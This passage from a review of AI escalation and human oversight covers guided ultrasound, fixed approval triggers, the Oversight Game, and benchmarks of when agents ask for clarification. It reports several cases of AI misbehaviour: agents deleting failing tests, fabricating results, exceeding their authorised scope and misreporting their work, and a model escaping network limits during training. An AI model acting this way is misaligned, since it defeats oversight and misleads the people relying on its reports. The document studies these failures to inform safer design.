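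The nurses had more trouble with individual views. They recorded a usable clip for 77.5% to 97.5% of patients, depending on the view, while the experts did so for at least 98.3% on every view. The nurses did worst on the large vein that returns blood from the lower body to the heart.

HeartFocus was also good at detecting when its guidance had failed. It recorded 67.4% of the nurses' clips automatically, and 99.7% of those were usable. When no clip met its standard, the nurse could save the best one, and 93.9% of these were usable. The nurses recorded the remaining 11.3% manually, and only 40.5% of those were usable. By these figures, about four-fifths of all the unusable clips were manual recordings. A clinic could have an expert repeat only the manually recorded views, which would combine an observation request with deferral.

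*Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for the lungs. Nurses, medical assistants and respiratory therapists scanned 176 patients with shortness of breath. They obtained images of diagnostic quality in 98.3% of examinations, with no significant difference from the experts' scans.

Guidance has been less successful outside large hospitals. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026), ten beginners in rural and remote Australia, including nurses, doctors and Aboriginal health workers, scanned 181 patients using software from the company behind Caption Guidance. The images taken beside the breastbone were good enough in 72.4% of patients, and those taken from the tip of the heart in 54.7%. Only 81 patients (45%) had good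 enough images from both positions. The researchers considered this adequate for occasional use when no trained sonographer is available, but not for routinely replacing sonographers.

The rural beginners had little contact with heart specialists, and their patients had not been chosen for being easy to scan. Larger patients were less likely to have a complete set of usable images. The hospital results are probably closer to the best guidance can do than to what a remote clinic should expect.

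### What the guidance itself adds

None of these studies had the same beginners scan without guidance, so some of the success may be due to the training. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, made that comparison. Fourteen novices, who had 20 minutes of teaching, and ten trainee doctors with more experience scanned the hearts of three volunteers with and without guidance. The software labelled structures, graded the image and showed how to move the probe.

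*Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* (2026) reports the same team's parallel test on the upper right abdomen, in which the software provided labels and grades but no directions. The table gives the median scanning time and the share of recordings that showed the correct plane.

| Scan and operators | Time without AI | Time with AI | Correct plane without AI | Correct plane with AI |
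|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, novices | 75 s | 136 s | 17% | 26% |
| Heart, experienced | 66 s | 98 s | 37% | 60% |
| Abdomen, novices | 53 s | 85 s | 62% | 54% |
| Abdomen, experienced | 28 s | 44 s | 77% | 80% |

Image quality improved significantly only among experienced operators scanning the heart, from 37% to 60%. The novices spent significantly longer on both scans without clearly producing better images. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices lacked the hand skills to carry out the instructions. With so few operators, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The nurses in the hospital trials also had much more practice before they started.

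Feedback on quality alone sometimes helps. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices* (Lenning et al., 2023) describes a trial that randomly assigned 30 nurses and emergency technicians to scan the abdomen with or without a live quality grade. The median image score was 5 out of 5 with the grade and 4 without it, but scanning with the grade took longer. Each operator performed ten scans, and so had more time to learn how moving the probe affected the grade.

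Most of this research measures whether experts find the images usable. Huh and Park caution that better images don't prove better outcomes for patients, which would have to be shown in comparative trials.

### Photographs that need a second attempt

An ultrasound operator gets feedback while still holding the probe. A patient who sends in a photograph may not learn until much later that it was too blurred, and then has to start again. Patients in the British melanoma trial often didn't. An immediate check on the phone would probably work better, because the patient would still be holding the camera.

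The check should also identify what is wrong with the image, as Jalaboi and colleagues' network does for skin photographs. In an eye clinic, a member of staff usually takes the photograph, and rejecting it can delay the people waiting.

### Robots that need a hand

Robots can often move their own cameras but may need a person to pass them an object or clear the way. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) describes earlier work by Knepper and others, in which an assembly robot asked its human teammates aloud for help with objects it couldn't reach. Unlike teammates, who want the job finished, people in the street have their own plans. Whether they help also depends on how much they trust the robot and whether approaching it seems risky.

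A willing passer-by may still not know what to do. In the role-play exercise in *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), participants in box costumes acted as robots that needed help from pedestrians, in one case to press the button at a traffic light. A pedestrian gestured at the button to check, and the "robot" confirmed by stepping back and moving towards the button again. Pressing a button changes what a robot can do rather than what it can observe, but a request to move an obstacle would raise the same problem.

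People may also fail to recognise the request. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) is a field study of a box-shaped robot that waved a flagpole when it needed help. Passers-by had to look through a peephole to find out what the robot was uncertain about. Nine people walked on without realising it needed help, and two of them took the waving flag for a greeting. Participants began to interpret the movement as a request only after the robot added sounds. In the formula above, each of these misunderstandings lowers *v*, however useful the new view would have been. A spoken request that names the object and the movement would avoid some of them.

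### When a better view cannot help

Some facts aren't visible from any angle. A single photograph can't show whether a mole has changed since last year, so the system should ask the patient or look for an earlier picture. Moving the camera was unlikely to help with 44% of the unanswerable VizWiz photographs on which the annotators agreed. The object might have been absent, or the question ambiguous.

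Sometimes the person can't make the change. A patient who lives alone may be unable to photograph a mole on their own back, and a novice may understand an arrow on the ultrasound screen but be unable to tilt the probe correctly. Repeating the instruction then wastes time, so the system should offer an alternative, such as asking a relative to take the photograph or booking an appointment.

The hardest failures to detect are those caused by the model's lack of knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' training method, every cropped example starts with a question that the model can answer from the full picture, so a wrong answer after cropping can reasonably be attributed to framing. The training data contain no examples of an object that is fully visible but unfamiliar to the model, so a model trained this way could respond to such an object by telling the user to move the camera.

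A sharp retake can help show whether the system's low confidence came from blur or from an unfamiliar lesion. In an invented example, blur accounts for 50 of 100 low-confidence photographs and unfamiliar lesions for the other 50. Sharp retakes settle 45 of the blurred cases and none of the unfamiliar ones. Of the 55 cases that remain, 50 (91%) involve unfamiliar lesions, so the system should send all 55 to a specialist rather than request a third picture. The system must check that each retake is sharp, because a second blurred photograph gives almost no evidence about whether the system would recognise the lesion.

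## The view that people should fix the triggers in advance

The rules so far depend on the system's own estimates, such as its chance of error or the likely benefit of asking. If an estimate is wrong, the system may never escalate the case. With a fixed trigger, people decide beforehand which cases need a person, however confident the system is. One example is NICE's condition that a dermatologist review patients with the two darkest skin types. Other triggers depend on the stakes (any payment above £1,000), whether anyone can undo the action (deleting a backup) or the type of action (sending a message outside the company).

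### When the stakes settle the question

Chow's rule itself supports fixed triggers when the stakes are extreme, because its threshold (the loss from a check divided by the loss from an error) becomes tiny. In an invented example, an office agent can consult a person who catches every mistake, and each consultation counts as a loss of 10 units.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
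|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for the user to edit | 5 | Never worth asking |
| Move an appointment | 100 | 10% |
| Delete the only copy of a patient's records | 100,000 | 0.01% |

A bad draft does less harm than stopping to check with a person, so the agent shouldn't ask, however unsure it is. It could safely skip the check on a deletion only if its chance of error were below 1 in 10,000. An operator would need about 30,000 past deletions without a mistake to be 95% confident of an error rate that low. Hardly anyone has such a record, so in practice the rule becomes "always ask before deleting records". The agent's confidence is useful for deciding whether to ask only when a mistake would do more harm than a bad draft but less than a wrong deletion.

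The case for fixed triggers is even stronger if the agent pursues something its operator doesn't want. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. It could be rightly confident that the remaining tests will pass, so better calibration wouldn't make it ask. An agent may also hide a problem it has detected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work in which agents fabricated files or gave unsupported results when they ran into obstacles.

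### Two incidents from September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Training an agent to persist through obstacles may therefore also train it not to ask for input.

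This is good evidence that a capable model can fail to seek permission when it should. But the news reports don't include a failure rate or the model's confidence, so the model may have been confidently wrong or may have carried on despite low confidence. The problem also seems to vary between models. OpenAI says that in its own tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

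The other incident involved a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training. On 20 September it got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The fixed rule failed here too, because the network didn't fully enforce it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this kind of automatic monitoring as a second layer of defence against misaligned actions. Fixed triggers need similar enforcement outside the agent, since an agent that ignores its limits may also ignore an instruction to ask a human.

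### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent could come to ask a person without external enforcement. They build on the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model in which an agent permits intervention only if it is uncertain about its objective and treats the person's choice as evidence about that objective.

The Oversight Game puts a control layer around a pretrained agent, which stays unchanged and proposes an action at each step. The control layer chooses to "play" (act) or "ask", and the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

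| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can keep or replace the action, or shut the system down |

The person can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

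Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing at some point, the person doesn't lose by it. The proof assumes that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single shared function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives: when one player alone changes its policy, its expected total reward, *V*, changes by exactly as much as Φ. For a switch from asking to playing,

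change in *V*(agent) = change in Φ

change in *V*(person) = change in Φ + change in *U*

where *U* is a part of the person's reward that depends only on the agent's policy. The proof also assumes that *U* doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, which rules out a separate benefit to the person from being asked. If the agent gains, Φ has risen, so the person can't be worse off.

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then trivial, because whatever benefits one player benefits the other. If oversight always prevents harm and only the next step matters, the best policy is to ask and oversee when

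chance of an unsafe action > (penalty for asking + penalty for overseeing) / penalty for an unsafe action

This is Chow's rule again. Overman and Bayati also prove that if any pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight by changing only its own policy while still avoiding unsafe actions.

The pretrained agent can have any objective, but the control layer's objective must match or nearly match the person's. Suppose each player's reward can differ from a common one by up to *κ* at each step, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before. When the agent gains by playing, the person then loses at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*). With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, this limit is 40 units, not far below the 50-unit penalty for an unsafe action in the researchers' first simulation. The guarantee can therefore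 be weak even when the objectives differ only slightly.

In that simulation, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated person knew only which moves were immediately safe, and picked one of those at random when overseeing. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, with the two players intervening at 28.2% of steps.

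The main experiment used 144 tasks with software tools, such as placing a first trade for a user who hasn't said what to buy or how much. Two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the person, so no people took part, and overseeing a risky step always made it safe. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. The tasks came with labels for the risky steps and for the probability and severity of harm, and these labels determined the rewards. So the agent learned to recognise triggers that someone else had defined, and the test doesn't show whether it would ask about a danger that the labels left out.

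### Whether the person can use the trigger

When a fixed trigger brings a person in, that person still has to judge the case, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at this. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People also get less practice as the agent takes over more of the work, so they become less able to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare cases in which they are most needed.

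Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a tired person's approvals as signs of success, they may reward the agent for confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve.

The argument is plausible, but the paper is a review with no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from people overseeing coding agents, and some from essay writing, chatbots and older forms of automation. The training loop is a hypothesis, which the paper calls "potential". The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent expects the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. This makes adaptation harder, but doesn't show that people can't do it.

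The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include fixed triggers. An agent would need explicit verification before a consequential action, and would have written limits on what it may do without approval. For less urgent work, it would finish a logical unit of work and submit all the changes together. Reviewers might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and managers could plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Because too many requests lead to approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues would reserve approvals for decisions that need human judgement.

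The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, such as watching for a gradual loss of accuracy, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. An intervention may follow a policy set in advance or an expert's judgement at the time. Either way, the person needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and the intervention must still be feasible. For example, requiring a dermatologist to approve every "harmless" result is useless if the dermatologist cannot see the photograph.

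Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that neither of two official overseers would take responsibility. They didn't measure whether the template reduces harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need guardrails before deployment.

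### What the law requires

According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs and guard against relying too much on the system. The overseers must also be able to intervene and to override, reverse or disregard the system's outputs. These requirements don't set a confidence level for escalation, so they seem compatible with fixed triggers, thresholds or a mixture. They would be harder to reconcile with the Oversight Game's rule that nobody can override an agent that chooses to act.

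The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply it to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July and postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products covered by EU safety legislation have until 2 August 2028. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national arrangements for checking compliance.

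### Rules as a minimum

The main objection to fixed triggers is that they interrupt people for routine actions and miss unforeseen ones. Suppose an agent sends 200 external messages a week, of which two would cause harm. If a person must approve every message, they make 100 checks for each harmful one they find, so the rule is worthwhile only if a harmful message is more than 100 times as bad as a check. The rule also wouldn't catch the agent leaking information by putting a file in a public folder. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that nobody can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, for an agent built to work flexibly.

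An operator can catch more unforeseen actions by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, and requiring approval for everything else. This causes more interruptions and still misses harmful combinations of permitted actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives the example of a database read that is acceptable alone but may indicate a leak if an external message follows it.

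One proposed design for applications built around agents combines fixed triggers with discretionary ones. A written specification lists the actions that always need review, and separate software intercepts them, whatever the agent proposes. An agent can also request a review when it is uncertain. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, decides whether to forward that request, and can start a review itself if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. The orchestrator can't expand its permissions or switch off the mandatory checks. But a faulty orchestrator could fail to forward an agent's request, so the most important triggers belong in the specification.

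If *t(x)* is 1 when a rule requires escalation and *r(x)* is 1 when the system chooses it, the combined rule is

escalate when max(*t(x)*, *r(x)*) = 1

The agent can request extra reviews but can't skip those the rules require. Suppose the rules cover 70 of 100 harmful actions and the agent asks about 18 of the other 30. People then review 88. If the agent becomes overconfident and stops asking, they still review 70, whereas with no rules they would review none.

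Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times in each of three scenarios. Reviews ranged from about one for every 13 tool calls in a research task to one for every 3.5 in a supply-chain task. In half of the runs, they showed every agent tools that it had no permission to use. The agents proposed 187 forbidden actions in those runs, and the software blocked them all without a person's decision. When an action is never acceptable, blocking it is therefore better than requesting approval. A script approved every action sent for review, so the prototype provides no evidence on how well people would have judged those actions.

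Mandatory reviews also use some of the escalation budget. If people can review 10% of actions and the rules already require review of 8%, the system can ask about only another 2%. An operator who adds a rule for a routine action may therefore leave no review capacity for a request about something nobody foresaw.

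## Do systems ask when they should?

Fixed triggers cover only the dangers that people foresee. In other cases, a person gets involved only if the system asks, and it can err by going ahead when it needs help or by asking when it doesn't. The first error lowers recall, which is the share of cases needing a request in which the system makes one. The second lowers precision, which is the share of the system's requests that are necessary. A system that asks about everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so a test that reports only one of the two can mislead.

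### Pictures that need a person's help

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that read both images and text. Each test starts with an uninformative picture, a question and a list of options. The list has four possible answers (one right), a way to decline, and at least one useful request, such as asking to move the blocks that hide an object. If the model picks a useful request, it gets the next picture in a sequence, with the blocks shifted a little. The test ends when the model answers, declines or runs out of requests.

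There are seven scenarios. The table includes the results for GPT-5.2, the newest model tested.

| What is wrong with the picture | A useful request | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks hide the object | Move the blocks | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Someone walks in front of the camera in a video | Wait or rewind | 0.0% | 0.2 |
| The viewpoint is unhelpful | Rotate the object | 7.8% | 0.1 |
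| The image is badly corrupted | Improve its quality | 36.6% | 0.3 |
| A sketch has only its first stroke | Add more detail | 13.6% | 0.1 |
| The video hasn't yet reached the relevant moment | Look at a later frame | 21.7% | 0.5 |
| The photograph cuts off part of the object | Move the camera | 93.6% | 0.0 |

The researchers built these tests from seven existing datasets. Models could guess many of the answers from the first picture, so the researchers removed every test that at least six of the 22 models got right immediately. That left 7,557 of the original 17,909 tests, and average accuracy on the first picture fell from 32.5% to 6.4%.

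The models were right 79.8% of the time on average when they saw the clear picture from the start, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to ask for it. For objects hidden behind blocks, the figures were 98.3% and 8.2%, so the models could recognise the objects but rarely got a person to uncover them.

GPT-5.2's score on the cropped photographs is an exception, since it answered nearly all of them without asking. De Min and colleagues suspect the photographs were in its training data. Its accuracy averages 13.3% on the other six scenarios.

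### Requests that make no sense

Larger models weren't reliably better at this. InternVL3 was right 27.1% of the time with 1 billion parameters and 12.7% of the time with 8 billion. The smaller model also made more requests, so it may have been better at detecting missing information.

To check, the researchers replaced the useful requests with ones from other scenarios, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. A model that understood the problem should not have chosen these. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL3, which had seldom asked before, chose requests 90% less often. But the models that had asked more often, including the small InternVL3, kept choosing them. One of these, LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model, increased its request rate from 37% to 49%.

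These models were apparently just reluctant to choose to decline. In the original test, that reluctance raised their accuracy, because even a blindly chosen request could produce a clearer picture. A high request rate is therefore weak evidence that a model knows when it needs help.

Hints had mixed results. Adding a sentence suited to each scenario, for example that rotating the object might give a better view, raised average accuracy from 17.5% to 25.8%, but in 16% of tests the models kept making requests until they reached the limit. OpenAI's o4-mini improved much more than the average, from 34.0% to 55.7%, so an operator who knows what usually goes wrong with users' pictures may be able to raise accuracy substantially by adding one sentence to the prompt.

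Showing the models their earlier pictures and choices raised the average number of requests from 0.5 to 1.8, but accuracy fell by 7 points because the models tended to repeat past requests. Worked examples also helped little. With one example of a hidden object being uncovered, models often copied the example's answer or kept asking until they ran out of turns. They averaged 6.7% with one example and 12.0% with three.

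A list of options also makes the task easier than it would be in real use, because the model doesn't have to think of the request itself. When the openly available models wrote their own replies, the best of them made a valid request only 10.7% of the time. Inviting Qwen2.5-VL-72B to tell the user what to do raised its rate from 7.0% to 39.5%. With that invitation, it made a valid request in 63.6% of the cases with a hidden object but only 1% of those with an unhelpful viewpoint.

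### Rewarding a model for asking

De Min and colleagues also trained two small models to ask, using about 27,000 examples from two of the seven scenarios, the sketches and the cropped photographs. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward:

1. The model receives a picture, which may be clear or unclear, and responds to it eight times.
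2. A right answer earns 1. A valid request earns *r*, which the researchers set at 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the whole training run. Anything else earns 0, including declining.
3. The training method compares each reward with the average of the eight, and makes the responses that beat the average more likely.

Each example ends after one response, so a request earns its reward whether or not the next picture would have helped. If *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, answering earns *p* on average and a valid request earns *r*. The model therefore earns the most by asking when

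*p* < *r*

The value of *r* sets a confidence threshold, as in Chow's rule. At *r* = 0.75, the model should ask when it is less than 75% likely to be right. At *r* = 1, answering never earns more than asking, so the model has no incentive to stop asking.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B behaved much as this predicts. Training raised its accuracy from 11.0% to 37.4% at *r* = 0.5, with 0.9 requests per test, and to 38.6% at *r* = 0.75, with 1.2 requests. With equal rewards, the model made 15.1 requests per test and its accuracy fell well below those levels. In the scenario where the relevant moment comes later in the video, it made 18.6 requests and was right 5.4% of the time.

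The second model, LLaVA-NeXT with the Mistral language model, did much better with equal rewards, and its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7% with 3.7 requests. When a model is certain of the answer, equal rewards make asking and answering worth the same, so the formula doesn't determine which it will do with a clear picture. Rewarding a request less than a right answer is still safer. LLaVA-NeXT was only about 2 points more accurate than Qwen at *r* = 0.75, and it made three times as many requests.

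The training partly carried over to scenarios that the models hadn't practised. Qwen's accuracy on the videos rose from 12.4% to 55.6% at *r* = 0.75. But its accuracy on hidden objects reached only 13.6%, and it made only 0.2 requests per test, although it recognised every object in the clear pictures. The reward also discourages the model from declining to answer, even when no new picture could help, because a blind guess among four answers earns 0.25 on average and declining earns nothing.

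ProactiveBench provides little evidence about needless requests. Its filter removed most of the pictures that let models answer immediately, and an extra request doesn't lower a model's accuracy if its final answer is right. No live person took part, and every valid request produced the next picture, whereas patients in the British melanoma trial sent fewer than half of the new photographs the nurse requested. ProactiveBench also included no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5.2, so current systems may do better.

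### Unclear questions about clear pictures

A user's question about a picture can be unclear even when the picture is fine. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built a test called ClearVQA for this problem. They took clear questions about pictures and made them vague by removing the words that identified an object, leaving out what the user wanted to know, or misspelling a key word. Twelve volunteers checked that the test questions were unclear in realistic ways. Because the test mixes clear and unclear questions, it measures both asking when there is no need and failing to ask when there is.

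The researchers trained a model, Ask-LLaVA, in two stages. It first learned from example conversations, which included clear questions with direct answers. It then learned from pairs of responses, where the preferred response asked for clarification if the question was unclear and answered directly, rather than asking for clarification, if it was clear.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
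| GPT-4V | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 71% |
| Ask-LLaVA 13B, first stage only | 45% | 92% |
| Ask-LLaVA 13B, both stages | 54% | 94% |

For every 100 unclear questions in the test, GPT-4o asked for clarification on about 44 and made about 18 needless requests. The fully trained model asked for clarification on about 54 and made only three or four needless requests, but it still answered nearly half of the unclear questions without asking.

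Asking raised the trained model's score for correct answers from 31.6 to 37.9 out of 100. GPT-4 played the user and could reply only "yes" or "no". A real user would probably have explained what they meant, which could have helped more.

### Coding agents with missing instructions

Agents that write software face the same choice over longer tasks, and often can't tell at the start what is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that strong models could usually complete and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. For example, they removed the definition of "quick" from a request to count "quick" pit stops. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a fact only if the question targeted it. Half of the tasks involved changing existing software, and the other half writing database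 queries.

The pass rates in the table are the share of tasks the agent completed in at least one of three attempts. They come from the paper's own table and differ slightly from the figures in its text.

| Model and task | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, queries | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
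| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Here, recall is the share of missing facts that the agent obtained by asking. The two GPT models mostly missed the gaps and went ahead without asking. On the queries, Gemini found many more of the gaps but also asked a lot of irrelevant questions.

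The pass rates make the agents' judgement look worse than the recall figures do, because an agent fails if it misses even one fact. An agent that independently finds each of four missing facts 80% of the time will find all four in 41% of tasks. But no model's recall came close to 80%, so low recall is a real weakness.

Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

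Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and four of them uncover four of the five missing facts. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%. An agent therefore can't earn a high score by asking about everything. But the formula weights recall and precision equally, which is wrong for a task where a bad guess could delete a database and a needless question takes ten seconds to answer.

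Agents often have to start work before they can find out what information is missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A rule that allows questions only at the start would therefore have prevented most of its useful ones.

More reasoning may not solve the problem. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted details from 419 programming problems. In one, the instruction to output "the square of A + B" no longer specified whether to square the sum or only A. Extra reasoning improved the code that six models wrote, but barely helped them spot the ambiguities. The models' performance also fell sharply when a problem had several ambiguities.

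Fang and colleagues also penalise late questions. A useful question in round *i* scores 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 in the first round, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The agent's total is then divided by the highest total possible in the number of rounds it used. If two details are missing and the agent asks an irrelevant question before asking about each of them, it scores (0.63 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.69. But an agent that asks one useful question and then stops scores a perfect 1, even if other details are missing, so the researchers also compare the number of rounds used with the number needed.

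### The newest models

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit, but then had to write the software without further help.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 63%. The researchers also measured how two weaker models did when they asked no questions and when they had complete instructions.

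| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap between no information and full information for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Earlier, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that interaction helped, improving performance on vague software problems by up to 74%.

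These results are more encouraging than HiL-Bench's, but the newer test was easier in that its instructions told the agents to clarify the details that mattered for delivery, so they didn't have to decide for themselves whether to ask. It also put no limit on questions and didn't penalise needless ones. The researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra with complete instructions, so the results don't show how many of its failures came from missed questions. GPT-6 Astra had also helped to write the tasks and the tests, which may have favoured it.

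An agent can also ask the right question but misunderstand the reply. Li and colleagues questioned each agent about the client's requirements after the conversation. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. If the agent stated its understanding before starting work, the client could correct some of these errors.

In the real conversations behind the jobs, clients revealed about 69% of the missing requirements in the first quarter of the conversation. They revealed the rest later, so an agent that can ask only at the beginning may have to guess those.

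### When a wrong guess does damage

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on operating live computer systems, where an agent that misread a vague instruction could change the wrong server rather than just spoil a query. It varied how clearly an instruction stated its purpose and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, across 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents. The agents included versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

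When the target was unclear, agents tended to act on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had little effect on their behaviour. This is a serious failing, because under the value-of-information rules described earlier, an agent should become more willing to ask as the stakes rise. It also strengthens the case for fixed triggers on dangerous actions, since an operator can't count on the agent to be more careful when the stakes are higher.

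### Needless questions and training

Researchers have begun to count needless questions more heavily against systems. *ClarEval* (2026) tests eleven coding agents and penalises redundant questions. *CONTRA* (2026) adds 80 complete problems to the 419 ambiguous ones from ClarifyCodeBench, so any question about a complete problem lowers an agent's precision.

Training can improve agents' judgement in text tasks as well as in tasks with pictures. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a reward based on Ask-F1. After training, the model found more of the missing facts, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. The gains carried over between software and database tasks, which suggests that the model had learned more than which facts are often missing.

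*CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification only when it is worthwhile. The agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and its overall accuracy in deciding whether to ask was 83.95%, the best of the methods compared. Because the overall figure is lower, the agent must have done worse on clear instructions, asking needlessly about at least 16% of them. If most instructions are clear, most of its questions could be unnecessary. For example, given 90 clear instructions and 10 vague ones, it would ask at least 14 needless questions and about nine useful ones.

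### How often an agent asks in use

The benchmarks all use simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how real users worked with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a sample of 500,000 sessions. On more complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often, and users also interrupted it more often. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to Anthropic's summary.

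The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for passwords or access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. Many of these stops would count as requests for input, but only some resemble the cases in a benchmark that removes facts from instructions.

This is useful evidence that an agent can ask fairly often in ordinary work, but it doesn't establish that the agent asks at the right times. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often the agent asks. Claude classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented manual checks of the underlying conversations.

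Interruptions give a rough indication of how often the agent failed to ask a question it should have. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, some of which the agent could presumably have requested. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops). If the 32% applies to them too, they supplied missing context or a correction in about 3% of turns. But this counts only the problems that users noticed. More than 40% of experienced users' sessions approved every action automatically, and a user who isn't watching closely may discover a wrong assumption much later, or never.

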